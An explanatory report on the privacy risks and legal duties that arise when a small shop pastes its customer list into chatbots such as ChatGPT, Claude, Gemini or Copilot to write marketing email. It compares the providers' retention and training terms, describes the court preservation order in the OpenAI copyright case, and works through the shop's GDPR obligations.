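# Pasting customer records into chatbots to write marketing email: privacy risks, legal duties, misuse and controls

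## How a customer list becomes a batch of sales emails

Businesses have long sent sales email in bulk by mail merge, in which software inserts each customer's name from a list into a template. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Copilot can write a separate message for each customer. To do this it needs some facts about each person, and the quickest way to supply them is to copy the customer list into the chat. This sends the records to the provider, the company that runs the chatbot, usually without the customers' knowledge.

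To the employee, this looks like ordinary work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that writing was the largest category of work use in all four countries, at 28 to 42 per cent of work conversations. Writing was also the largest category in *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which classified about 5.5 million sessions of Microsoft's workplace chatbot, M365 Copilot Chat. Neither study measures sales email separately, but OpenAI, the provider of ChatGPT, promotes that use. Its *ChatGPT for sales* (2025) includes a ready-made prompt for a renewal pitch to a named customer, with a slot for pasting in that customer's renewal history.

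### One row, from the spreadsheet to the inbox

Suppose a small shop that sells coffee equipment keeps its 2,000 customers in a spreadsheet with five columns. One (invented) row looks like this:

| Name | Email address | Last purchase | Birthday | Staff notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller | maria.keller@example.com | Burr grinder, 3 Nov 2026 | 14 May 1971 | Late delivery in March, was upset. Husband home after surgery, wants machines that are easy to clean. |

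An employee asks a chatbot to write each customer a warm, personal message that mentions their last purchase and suggests something from the winter range, then pastes the whole customer sheet below the request. The task needs only the names, the purchases and perhaps part of the notes. But copying the whole sheet is easier than choosing columns, so the chatbot also receives birthdays, email addresses and a remark about the health of Maria's husband, who may never have bought anything from the shop.

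A customer list pasted into ChatGPT will probably become an attachment. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, any paste of more than 10,000 characters now becomes one automatically, though the user can move it back into the text field. The provider receives the same text either way. When the employee presses send, the browser encrypts the text, and the provider's servers decrypt it so that the model can process it.

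The servers next convert the text into tokens, the units a language model processes. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* suggests allowing about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Maria's row has roughly 180 characters. If we round up to 200 per customer, the full list has 400,000 characters, or about 100,000 tokens. The true count is probably somewhat higher, because email addresses and dates tend to split into more pieces than ordinary words. The conversion doesn't protect privacy, because each token number stands for a fixed piece of text, and anyone with the table that matches numbers to text can recover Maria's name.

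The model then writes its reply one token at a time, basing each token on the request, the list and what it has already written. Its parameters do not change as it writes. If the provider trains a later model on the conversation, it does so separately, using the stored copy.

A 120-word message takes about 160 tokens, so 2,000 of them take about 320,000, which is more than three times the size of the list and too many for one reply. As of the GPT-5.5 generation, OpenAI allowed the reasoning models on its paid plans 128,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. A third-party guide, AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026), put the combined limit in September 2026 at 256,000 tokens on most paid plans and 27,000 for the standard model on the free plan. OpenAI's *Pricing* puts the free limit at about 12 pages of input, while the shop's list would fill about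 150.

So the employee works in batches. Records for fifty customers take up about 10,000 characters, or 2,500 tokens, and the chatbot returns about 8,000 tokens of finished messages. Forty batches cover all 2,000 customers. Even a free account can handle this, since free users get unlimited everyday text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The limits therefore change how many times the employee pastes, but the provider still receives every record.

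Some people upload the spreadsheet as a file instead, and the chatbot then handles it differently. According to the University of Maine System's *ChatGPT* guide to data analysis, ChatGPT examines the first several rows to learn the layout, then writes and runs code on the file. Such code can insert details like Maria's name and her grinder into 2,000 messages within seconds. It cannot by itself turn a staff note into a tactful sentence, so the messages may be less personal than the employee hoped. The provider still has the whole file, including the rows the model never loaded.

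The chatbot returns the messages as text in the chat or as a file to download. They repeat much of the customer data, so the conversation now holds Maria's details twice, once in her row and again in the message to her. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that regular chats stay in the account until the user or a workspace's own retention policy deletes them. How long a provider keeps the data after that depends on its terms. According to OpenAI's *Using Library to manage files in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically saves eligible uploads to a separate store, and deleting the chat doesn't delete the saved copy, so an employee who deletes the chat may well believe wrongly that the list is gone. With the memory feature on, ChatGPT may also carry details from chats and files into later conversations.

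Sending is the last step, and it usually happens outside the chatbot. The employee can paste the finished messages into a sixth column of the spreadsheet and have mail-merge software send each one to the address beside it. ChatGPT has also been able to send email itself since June 2026, for users on most paid plans who connect a Gmail or Outlook account. When a reporter tried it for 

*I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature* describes reviewing the message and clicking a button to allow it. This procedure suits a single reply better than a campaign of 2,000 emails.

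### Three ways to do the same job

Vendors have also built email drafting into products other than chatbots. Coda's *Use AI to Write 1,000 Customized Emails*, a template for an online document tool, has the user paste in a customer list, and the tool's AI then fills a column with drafts.

The employee could instead ask for a template with merge fields, which are slots such as {first_name} that mail-merge software on the sender's side fills in from the list. The request would describe the shop, the winter range and the tone, and name the available columns. The chatbot would return something like "Dear {first_name}, we hope you are enjoying your {last_purchase}", without ever receiving Maria's name. But a template can use only columns with short, tidy values, so the emails would leave out her late delivery and her wish for something easy to clean. The shop can partly make up for this by asking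 for several templates, say one for grinder owners and one for people who buy only beans, and using a spreadsheet rule to select one for each customer.

A third option is to ask the chatbot for code that sends the mail. *How to Write and Auto-Send an Email with ChatGPT* (2025), a how-to blog post, gives an example in Google Apps Script, a language for automating Google's office programs. The user gives ChatGPT a partial script and asks it to fill in the subject and body. The greeting contains a variable called "recipient", which the script replaces with real names only when it runs in the user's own spreadsheet.

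| Way of working | What reaches the chatbot's provider | What the messages can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Paste every row | The request, all 2,000 records with every copied column, and the finished messages | Anything in the row, including the staff notes |
| Template with merge fields | The request, the column names and the template | Columns with short, tidy values |
| Code that sends the mail | The request, the column names and the script | The same columns, plus any rules in the script |

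The last two rows of the table hold only while the employee keeps real records out of the chat. Pasting ten sample rows to show the layout discloses ten customers' records, and pasting the rows on which a script failed discloses those records too. Running the code can also disclose records. ChatGPT can run Python on an uploaded spreadsheet, but the upload puts the list on OpenAI's systems. According to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, that environment cannot make outside web requests, so it cannot send the emails either. A script on the shop's own computer can produce individually written messages by calling a language model once for each row, but this sends every record to a provider, just as pasting does.

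Customer records can also reach a chatbot without being pasted. HubSpot sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which sales teams use to store their contacts. It offers a connector that gives ChatGPT access to contact records and deal histories, and advertises it as a way to avoid pasting by hand. For the customer, the result is close to that of pasting, although the employee never sees a block of names go into the chat window.

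### Whose data, and under which account

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes every cell in Maria's row. The European Commission's *Application of the GDPR*, a plain-language guide to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, counts a business email address that names someone as personal data, but not a general company address such as info@. Replacing Maria's name with a customer number is called pseudonymisation if only the holder of a separate key can reverse it. According to the Commission, her row is still personal data after the replacement, as long as it can be traced back to her.

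The legal term for handling such data is "processing", which covers almost anything done with it. The University of Cambridge's *GDPR* glossary lists storage, consultation and "disclosure by transmission" among many other operations in its definition. Pasting the list into a chatbot is therefore processing, even if the shop never sends an email.

The controller, here the shop, is the organisation or person that decides why and how to use personal data and is responsible for that use. According to the European Commission, employees who handle data within an organisation are carrying out its tasks as controller, and the rules apply to small firms as well as large ones. A sole trader who mails customers is also a controller. The exemption for purely personal activity covers a private person using an address book to invite friends to a party, but not business use.

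A processor handles personal data only on the controller's instructions, under a contract. The Commission gives the example of a retailer that stores a backup of its client database with a cloud company, which makes the cloud company the retailer's processor. In another of its examples, a building subcontractor receives clients' contact details for a job and then uses them for its own marketing. The subcontractor also becomes a controller, because it is using the data for its own purposes. A chatbot provider could resemble either company, depending largely on what it may do with the text it receives, which depends on the account.

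A consumer account is a free or paid account under the provider's terms for individuals. A business account is an account or programming interface (API) that an organisation uses under contract, and the provider normally does not train its models on the organisation's data by default. ChatGPT Plus and Pro are paid plans but still count as consumer accounts. On its services for individuals, OpenAI may use chats and uploaded files to improve its models unless the user has switched that setting off. Since October 30, 2026, ChatGPT's mobile apps have let people stay signed in to two accounts, such as a personal one and a business one, and switch between them. Whether an employee pastes the customer list under the shop's contract or under their own personal terms may therefore depend on which account is open.

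### Exposure and misuse

Customers have the most at stake, although they have the least say in how their records are used. Maria gave the shop her address to get a grinder delivered, and she has no practical way of learning that a third company now holds it together with a note about her husband. The sender wants sales and saves hours of work, but it carries the legal responsibility and could lose customers' trust. Within the sender's business, the employee who uses the chatbot saves an afternoon, while the owner, who may not know about it, has to deal with any complaint. The chatbot provider gains a user and, under some terms, training material, but it has to protect the customer lists it receives and runs the risk that senders will use its model for spam or fraud.

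Using a chatbot to write marketing email from customer records can lead to two harms. The first is exposure of the records, which go to a company the customers did not choose and may then reach a reviewer, an intruder or another user. The second is misuse of the message, meaning email that is unlawful or deceptive, regardless of who wrote it or how carefully they protected the list.

Exposing customer data and sending improper email are separate harms, and either can occur without the other. If the shop pastes all 2,000 rows into the chatbot and then cancels the campaign, it has already exposed the data, even though no customer has received an email. If it instead asks for a template and fills it in locally, the chatbot's provider learns nothing about Maria, but the shop may still email her after she has unsubscribed or invent a discount deadline to hurry her. A precaution against one harm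 may therefore not prevent the other. For example, redaction, which removes identifying details before the text goes to the chatbot, protects Maria's record but doesn't stop the shop from sending her an email she never agreed to receive.

One harm can also lead to another. A fraudster who got hold of Maria's row would know which shop she uses, what she bought in November and that a late delivery upset her in March. The fraudster could then write a convincing email that appears to come from the shop, offers a refund for the delay and asks for her card number.

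## Providers' terms on keeping, reviewing and training on prompts

Once the shop's employee presses send, the provider's terms determine how long Maria's row may be stored, who may read it and whether it may be used to train later models. If the terms allow staff to read some chats, a reviewer may see Maria's row, but an outsider can't tell from the terms how likely that is, or whether the company deletes what it promises to delete. Terms also change, so the tables below give dates, although some help pages from Microsoft and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are undated.

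### Consumer accounts

Switching off OpenAI's training setting affects only new conversations, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, so it doesn't withdraw a customer list pasted the week before. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, but doesn't promise to remove all of it.

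OpenAI also lists four reasons authorised staff and contractors may open a user's chats: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve the models.

While Google's Keep Activity setting is on, Google may train on chats and have human reviewers read some of them, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Turning the setting off stops the training, but Google still stores each chat for 72 hours and may still use reviewers to protect its services and the public. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. This does little to protect the customers in a pasted list, because it hides which employee pasted the list but leaves Maria's name and email address in the text.

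Anthropic asks users to choose whether it may train on their data. It introduced the choice on 28 August 2025 in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), and existing users had to decide by 8 October to keep using Claude. Those who allow training also accept storage for up to five years, previously 30 days. MPG One's *Does Anthropic Train on Your Data?* quotes the terms as permitting training "unless you opt out".

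Microsoft trains on conversations with the personal version of Copilot unless the user opts out. The opt-out applies to future conversations and doesn't stop Microsoft from using them for product improvement, advertising or security. According to DeleteMe, which sells data-removal services, Microsoft excludes several groups' chats from training, including those of people who are not signed in and users in Brazil, South Korea and Vietnam.

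| Consumer service | Trains by default | How to opt out | Storage and deletion | Human review | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | Yes | Settings > Data Controls > "Improve the model for everyone" | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | For abuse, support, legal matters and model improvement | 2 Dec 2026 |
| Google: Gemini | Yes, while Keep Activity is on | Turn off Keep Activity | 18 months unless the user changes it; up to 3 years for reviewed chats, even after deletion | A subset of chats | 26 Oct 2026 |
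| Anthropic: Claude Free, Pro, Max | The user chooses at sign-up | Privacy settings | Up to 30 days after deletion; up to 5 years in training data if the user allows training | Chats flagged for safety | Undated; choice dates from 28 Aug 2025 |
| Microsoft: personal Copilot | Yes, for most signed-in adults | Privacy > "Training on conversation activity" | 18 months, unless the user deletes sooner | Safety and security uses continue after an opt-out | Undated |

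None of these consumer services comes with a processing contract or a zero-retention option.

Providers may also use chats to choose ads. ChatGPT now carries ads, though OpenAI says that it doesn't sell data or share conversations with advertisers. That promise doesn't by itself rule out OpenAI's own systems using a chat to choose an ad. In the personal version of Microsoft's Copilot, conversation history may shape the personalised ads a user receives, unless the user turns personalisation off. Google doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users if that changes. In July 2026, Anthropic repeated in *Updates to our Privacy Policy* that Claude has no ads. If a provider used the shop's chats to choose an ad, it would be using customers' details to target the employee.

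### Business accounts and zero retention

By default, OpenAI doesn't train on prompts sent through ChatGPT Business, ChatGPT Enterprise or its API. Google makes the same promise for Gemini in Workspace, its office suite for organisations, and adds that no human will review the content without permission. The choice Anthropic gave users in 2025 about training on their chats doesn't apply to Claude for Work or its API. *Microsoft Copilot browser assistants FAQs*, from the security vendor Magic Mirror Security, reports that Microsoft doesn't train its foundation models by default on prompts to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work accounts. The employer can still log those prompts for audits.

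These accounts also come with a contract under which the provider acts as the customer's processor. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024), for example, covers the API and the company's business services. The legal effect of such a contract depends on data-protection law.

| Business service | Trains by default | Storage and deletion | Processing contract | Zero retention | Date of terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
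| OpenAI: ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, API | No | Up to 30 days after deletion; 30 days for API logs | Yes | Certain API services, by agreement | Training Jan 2026; storage 2025; contract Feb 2024 |
| Google: Gemini app in Workspace | No | Administrator picks 3, 18 or 36 months; 72 hours with history off | Yes | No, because of the 72-hour minimum | 26 May 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude for Work, API | No | Up to 30 days after deletion; 30 days for API text | Yes | API and some coding tools, by agreement; not for the strongest models | Undated; model rule 9 June 2026 |
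| Microsoft: Microsoft 365 Copilot | No | Employer can keep chats for audit | Enterprise data protection terms | Depends on the employer's agreement | Undated |

Under zero retention, the provider discards the text as soon as it has processed it. OpenAI offers this to API customers who sign an amendment, and says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it never logs their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* describes a similar agreement for its API.

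Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' data storage for its most capable models, even from customers with zero-retention agreements, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The company argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of small variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. By default no employee can read the stored text, and when the system flags something, a log records each reviewer's access. Willing (2026) reported in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* that OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026, a system the company says can watch for risky activity while still supporting zero retention.

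Zero retention would rarely help the shop's employee because it mostly covers software that calls a model directly. A script that sends one row at a time could run under such an agreement, but rows pasted into Claude's chat window fall under Anthropic's standard storage rules, even for large organisations.

### What can outlast deletion

OpenAI and Anthropic erase deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions that include text flagged by their safety systems. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep a flagged chat for up to two years and its safety scores for up to seven, and the business terms contain the same periods. Anthropic may also train its safety models on flagged chats from consumer accounts, regardless of the user's training choice, according to its *Is my data used for model training?*. A safety system is unlikely to flag a request for an ordinary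 winter newsletter, but it might flag one for 2,000 messages with an invented deadline.

Feedback buttons are easier to trigger by accident. If a ChatGPT user has opted out of training but clicks thumbs up on a message, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. An employee who pasted all forty batches into one chat would make 2,000 records available for training with one click, compared with fifty if each batch had its own chat. Separate chats would not help on a personal Gemini account with Keep Activity off, because Google collects the last 24 hours of the user's chats along with the feedback, including uploaded files, and may keep the material for three years. Anthropic keeps a rated conversation for up to five years. Google doesn't train its Workspace models on Workspace customers' feedback and keeps it for up to 18 months.

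OpenAI also doesn't promise to delete a chat that it has already de-identified and separated from the user's account. Maria's details may remain in such a copy, depending on how thoroughly OpenAI removes information about people other than the account holder, which the retention terms don't specify. Switching off training at Anthropic keeps a user's stored chats out of future training, but Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* warns that the data stays in training runs already under way and in finished models.

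When a chatbot has a memory feature, users may have to delete its memories and their conversation history separately. Microsoft says that deleting everything the personal version of Copilot remembers does not delete the conversation history. Temporary chats in ChatGPT avoid some of this problem because ChatGPT does not create memories from them or train on them, although OpenAI may keep a copy for 30 days for safety purposes.

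If the shop links its customer database to ChatGPT and later disconnects it, the chatbot loses access to the database, but any records already drawn into a chat stay there until someone deletes the chat, according to OpenAI's *How chat retention works in ChatGPT*. The July 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* contains the same rule and adds that other apps may keep whatever Gemini has passed to them. Anthropic excludes raw content from connected services when it trains on consumer chats, unless the user copies that content into the conversation.

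### The court order to keep deleted chats

The last exception is that both OpenAI and Anthropic reserve the right to keep chats longer when the law requires it. In 2025, a court made OpenAI do so on a very large scale.

On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, magistrate judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, whether at a user's request or because a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025). The New York Times and other publishers, who are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had asked the court in January to make the company preserve its records of ChatGPT's output, arguing that it was deleting possible evidence. Wang at first refused a blanket order and asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that privacy laws and its users' wishes prevented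 this. Wang issued the order because, months later, the company had still made no commitment.

The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero retention, according to OpenAI. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. The inclusion of Team, which OpenAI now sells as ChatGPT Business, matters for small firms because a shop that had paid for a business account and been promised deletion within 30 days could still have its deleted chats kept under a legal hold.

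OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, then took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who rejected it on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that Stein accepted the inference that some users might delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

On 9 October the court approved an agreement between the two sides that ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve data as of 26 September (Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, 2025, *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*). OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to keep preserving data from certain listed accounts. Later that month, OpenAI said that it still held limited user data from April to September 2025, that only a small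 legal and security team could access it, and that it was not handing the data to the publishers at that time.

If an American shop had pasted its customer list into ChatGPT Plus in June 2025 and deleted the chat that evening, Maria's row could have remained in the preserved data after the order ended. The European exclusion depended on where the conversation came from, so it would not have covered the shop's German customers.

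In a separate dispute, the publishers sought a sample of 20 million chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. On 5 January 2026 the district court upheld orders to produce the sample in de-identified form, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business and API customers. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

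OpenAI has since used the first sample in its defence. In an October 2026 brief, it said its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that the publishers have asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversation logs. The copyright claims were still awaiting a ruling at the start of November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

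### Apps built on another company's model

Many email-writing tools run on another company's model. When an employee gives such a tool the customer list, the tool's developer receives the list and sends it to the model provider, usually through an API. Two companies then hold the records, each under its own terms. OpenAI removes API text from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise, but developers who build on its API decide how long their own applications keep customer content. A developer that advertises "we use OpenAI's API, which doesn't train on your data" may be right about OpenAI and still keep the list indefinitely.

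A cloud company may also be involved, since developers can rent Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic says that under the 30-day rule for the strongest models, text sent through Amazon's Bedrock service stays in Amazon's systems. The shop would then need to check the terms of the tool, the cloud company and the model's maker.

The extra party can also be a private individual. Gemini users can build small apps in a feature called Canvas and share them by link. Google warns that the creator of such an app can see whatever other people enter and save it anywhere, and that anyone with the public link can view and edit the data saved with the app. An employee who pastes a customer list into a shared newsletter-writing app might be giving it to a stranger.

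### The 2,000-customer list under two accounts

If the employee pastes the list into a free ChatGPT account with default settings on 1 December 2026 and deletes the chats the same day, OpenAI should erase them by 31 December. Until then, its terms allow it to train on the chats and to let authorised staff read them for that purpose. OpenAI may keep a de-identified copy for longer.

If the employee pasted the same 2,000 rows into a ChatGPT Business account, the same 30-day period would apply after the chats were deleted. But OpenAI would not train on the rows by default, and it would hold them under a processing contract with the shop. With either account, OpenAI would keep the whole list if the employee forgot to delete the chats.

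The differences between free accounts are larger. On a personal Gemini account with default settings, the list would stay until about June 2028 if nobody deleted it, and any part that a reviewer had read could remain until around December 2029. On a free Claude account with training allowed, a de-identified copy could remain in Anthropic's training data until December 2031, though deleting the chat would keep it out of future training. In either case, Maria could not delete anything herself, because only the employee who holds the account can use these controls.

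## Data-protection law on giving customer records to a chatbot

Maria cannot delete her row from the employee's chatbot account, but she has rights against the shop. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the shop is responsible for what happens to her data, even when an employee gives it to another company. The regulation was written before chatbots were in common use, so the shop faces much the same questions as if it were giving its list to a mailing house or a cloud company.

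### Whether the GDPR applies, and to whom

The GDPR applies to shops established in the European Union and to shops elsewhere that target customers there. An American shop that advertises grinders to Germans must therefore comply when it handles its German customers' records.

Sole traders cannot rely on the exemption for personal activity when they write marketing email, even if they work from home and use the same ChatGPT account for personal tasks. The regulation's preamble limits the exemption to activities with no connection to professional or commercial work, so a sales mailing isn't exempt even if some recipients are friends. Using an account that the provider labels "personal" doesn't change this.

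The shop normally remains the controller even if the employee chose the chatbot without asking. But an employee who takes the list to promote a side business becomes a controller for that use, and the shop has a security problem.

### The provider as processor or controller

A provider can lawfully act as the shop's processor only under a contract that meets Article 28. The contract must limit the provider to acting on the shop's documented instructions, bind the provider's staff to confidentiality and control its use of subcontractors. It must require the provider to delete or return the data when the service ends, and to help the shop answer requests from people such as Maria. The processing contracts that come with business accounts are meant to include these terms. A small shop will have to accept the provider's standard wording, but it must still choose a provider that offers sufficient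 guarantees.

Consumer accounts have no such contract. If the provider trains its models on the chats, it is using Maria's row for its own purpose, which makes it a controller for the training. Switching off training ends that use, but the contract is still missing, and the provider still decides how long to keep text for safety work. Lawyers could treat the provider as either a controller or a processor. If it is a controller, the shop has disclosed the list to another controller and needs a legal basis for doing so. If it is a processor, the shop has used it without the contract that Article 28 requires.

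Even with a processing contract in place, a processor that starts deciding for itself what the data is used for becomes a controller for that part of the processing under Article 28(10) of the GDPR. Anthropic's business terms, for example, let the company keep flagged chats for up to two years. Whether it keeps them on the customer's instructions or for its own purposes depends on the contract's wording and on how the company uses the text.

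The UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, raised the same issue in advice to a firm that wanted to use ChatGPT to draft letters to clients and prospective clients. It told the firm to establish whether OpenAI would be a controller, a processor or a joint controller, which decides the purposes and means of processing together with another organisation. The firm's plan resembles the shop's because staff would check each letter before sending it, but the firm was answering enquiries and the shop wants to advertise. The advice applies the UK's version of the GDPR, which is close to the EU's on these points. The ICO added that this was not legal advice and would not prevent later enforcement.

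Regulators can also act on the provider's side. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) reviews the Data Protection Commission's supervision of AI in Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters. Between 2021 and 2025, the Commission engaged with companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, on about 180 AI products and services. Most engagements ended in recommendations, and the Commission reports significant improvements in legal basis, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. The programme is voluntary and separate from formal inquiries, and it concerns how companies build and launch their products. It may give Maria a safer chatbot, but the shop still decides whether to paste her row into it.

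### A legal basis for the paste

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The shop could use Maria's data to deliver her grinder because it had a contract with her, but sending her a winter newsletter isn't necessary to perform that contract. For the newsletter, that leaves consent or legitimate interests. Under the regulation's preamble, direct marketing may be a legitimate interest, but customers can object to it, and separate rules on email often require their consent.

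To rely on legitimate interests, the shop must pass a three-part test. It must identify an interest, show that the processing is necessary to achieve it, and weigh it against the customers' interests and rights. In its advice on ChatGPT, the ICO accepted that growing a business could be a legitimate interest and that faster replies might improve service. It was more demanding about necessity, saying the firm would have to consider whether sharing data with OpenAI was proportionate to the wish for faster replies and whether a less intrusive alternative existed. The ICO recommended a written assessment and a record of the decisions based on it.

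If the provider is a processor, the shop doesn't need a separate legal basis for giving it the list, because the law treats the provider's work as part of the shop's own marketing and the same basis covers both. If the provider is a controller, the shop has to justify the disclosure as well, and the balance becomes harder to defend. Maria might expect a shop to write to her about coffee equipment, but she would hardly expect it to give her purchase records to a company that trains AI models on them.

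The shop must also consider why it collected the data. Article 6(4) lists factors for deciding whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, including the link between the two, the relationship with the customer, the nature of the data, the likely consequences and any safeguards. Writing to a recent buyer about related products is fairly closely linked to the sale, while training a general-purpose model has almost no connection to it. If the shop used a business account, it could argue that the purpose was still marketing and that only the tool had changed.

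Consent would avoid the balancing test, but it is hard to obtain properly. According to the ICO, the firm would need clear written consent before processing a client's data through ChatGPT, and should keep that consent separate from its client contracts. Changing the privacy policy would not count as consent. Clients would have to be free to refuse and still use the service. They would also need an effective way to withdraw consent, and the ICO told the firm to check whether a withdrawal would also apply to OpenAI's own processing. On a consumer account with training switched on, it might not, because a provider cannot easily remove one customer's row from a model it has finished training. For a single newsletter, the shop would probably find it easier to write a template than to collect 2,000 valid consents.

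### Which columns the chatbot needs

Under Article 5, personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. This is the duty of data minimisation. It applies to business accounts as well, because a good contract with the provider doesn't make an unnecessary column necessary. For the winter newsletter, the shop could go through its five columns like this:

| Column | Does the chatbot need it? | What the shop could do instead |
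|---|---|---|
| Name | No | Use a merge field and fill it in locally |
| Email address | No | Leave it to the mail-merge software |
| Last purchase | Perhaps the product, but not the date | Give product groups, such as "grinder owners" |
| Birthday | No, for a winter newsletter | Delete the column from the copy |
| Staff notes | Perhaps a preference | Write a short, neutral tag, such as "easy to clean" |

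The employee has no reason to send the chatbot an email address when other software delivers the message. A birthday is also unnecessary because it adds nothing to an offer on grinders. The case for leaving out the name is less clear, since a chatbot can place "Maria" naturally in a sentence, but a merge field can insert it almost as well.

The shop's best argument for sending individual rows is that it wants to write a different message to each customer, which a template can't fully do. However, a controller can't satisfy the necessity test by defining its purpose so narrowly that only the most intrusive method will achieve it. The shop would have to explain what individual messages achieve that a few templates could not, and whether personal detail improves results at all is an empirical question. Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies sending only the columns that the messages use.

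### The surgery in the staff notes

Maria's row includes the remark that her husband is home after surgery. This is health data, one of the special categories that Article 9 protects more strictly. The shop needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and one of the conditions in Article 9. A legitimate interest in marketing isn't one of those conditions, and explicit consent is the only one that could realistically fit a newsletter. It would have to come from the husband, because the information is about him, and he may never have spoken to the shop.

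The ICO considered a similar problem, because the firm's prospective clients might describe accident injuries without being asked. It accepted that an organisation can't always have an Article 9 condition in place when someone volunteers such information. The firm should then review as soon as possible whether it needs to keep the information, and delete it if not. By the same reasoning, the coffee shop should have deleted the remark from its spreadsheet in March, long before anyone considered using a chatbot.

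The ICO warned that special category data may also include what a reader can infer, so deleting "surgery" from a note about a hospital bed would not be enough to remove the health information. But a note that a customer "wants machines that are easy to clean" reveals nothing about anyone's health on its own, because many people want that.

### Telling customers, sending data abroad and assessing the risk

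Articles 13 and 14 require the shop to tell customers what it does with their data and who receives it. A processor counts as a recipient, so a business account doesn't remove this duty, though the shop may name a category of recipients where it can't name each company. The ICO suggested that the firm's privacy policy also explain what ChatGPT is, why and how the firm uses it, whether people review the output and how OpenAI uses the data, but did not think clients needed much technical detail. If an employee pastes records without permission, giving this notice is nearly impossible because the owner doesn't know about the practice.

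The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area. If the provider is in the US, the shop may be able to rely on the European Commission's 2023 adequacy decision, which covers American companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to that decision in September 2025. Otherwise, businesses generally use standard contract clauses approved by the Commission and assess the law of the receiving country. If the shop's contract is with the provider's Irish company, that company is usually the exporter of the data. The shop must still check that its processor has arranged the transfer properly, which is hard to do with a consumer account.

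Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment is a written study of the processing, its risks and the measures against them. A newsletter based on coffee purchases would probably not need one. EU regulators' guidance lists nine warning signs and recommends an assessment in most cases where two are present. Sensitive data and innovative technology are both on the list, so pasting the staff notes could make an assessment necessary.

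Article 32 requires the shop to match its security to the risk and to make sure staff handle personal data only on its instructions. For a small firm, the relevant measures are mostly ordinary: a business account, a rule about what staff may paste, and a copy of the spreadsheet without the sensitive columns. If the shop never gives instructions on chatbots, it will find it hard to blame the employee later.

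### Sending codes for names

The shop might replace "Maria Keller" with "C-0417", delete the email addresses and keep the key linking codes to names on its own computer. The chatbot would write a message to C-0417, and the shop would put Maria's name back before sending it. The coded record is still personal data for the shop, because the shop holds the key. Whether it is also personal data for the provider depends on a ruling from September 2025.

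*EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)*, decided by the Court of Justice of the EU in 2025, arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular Español in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on its preliminary decision about compensation. It passed some of their comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the privacy blog datenschutz notizen, the SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only the SRB could link back to people. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but the General Court partly sided with the SRB and annulled the EDPS's decision.

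The Court of Justice overturned that judgment and sent the case back, but it agreed with the lower court on the main point, that pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for everyone. Depending on the circumstances, pseudonymisation may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, the test includes whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data in the same words as the GDPR, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

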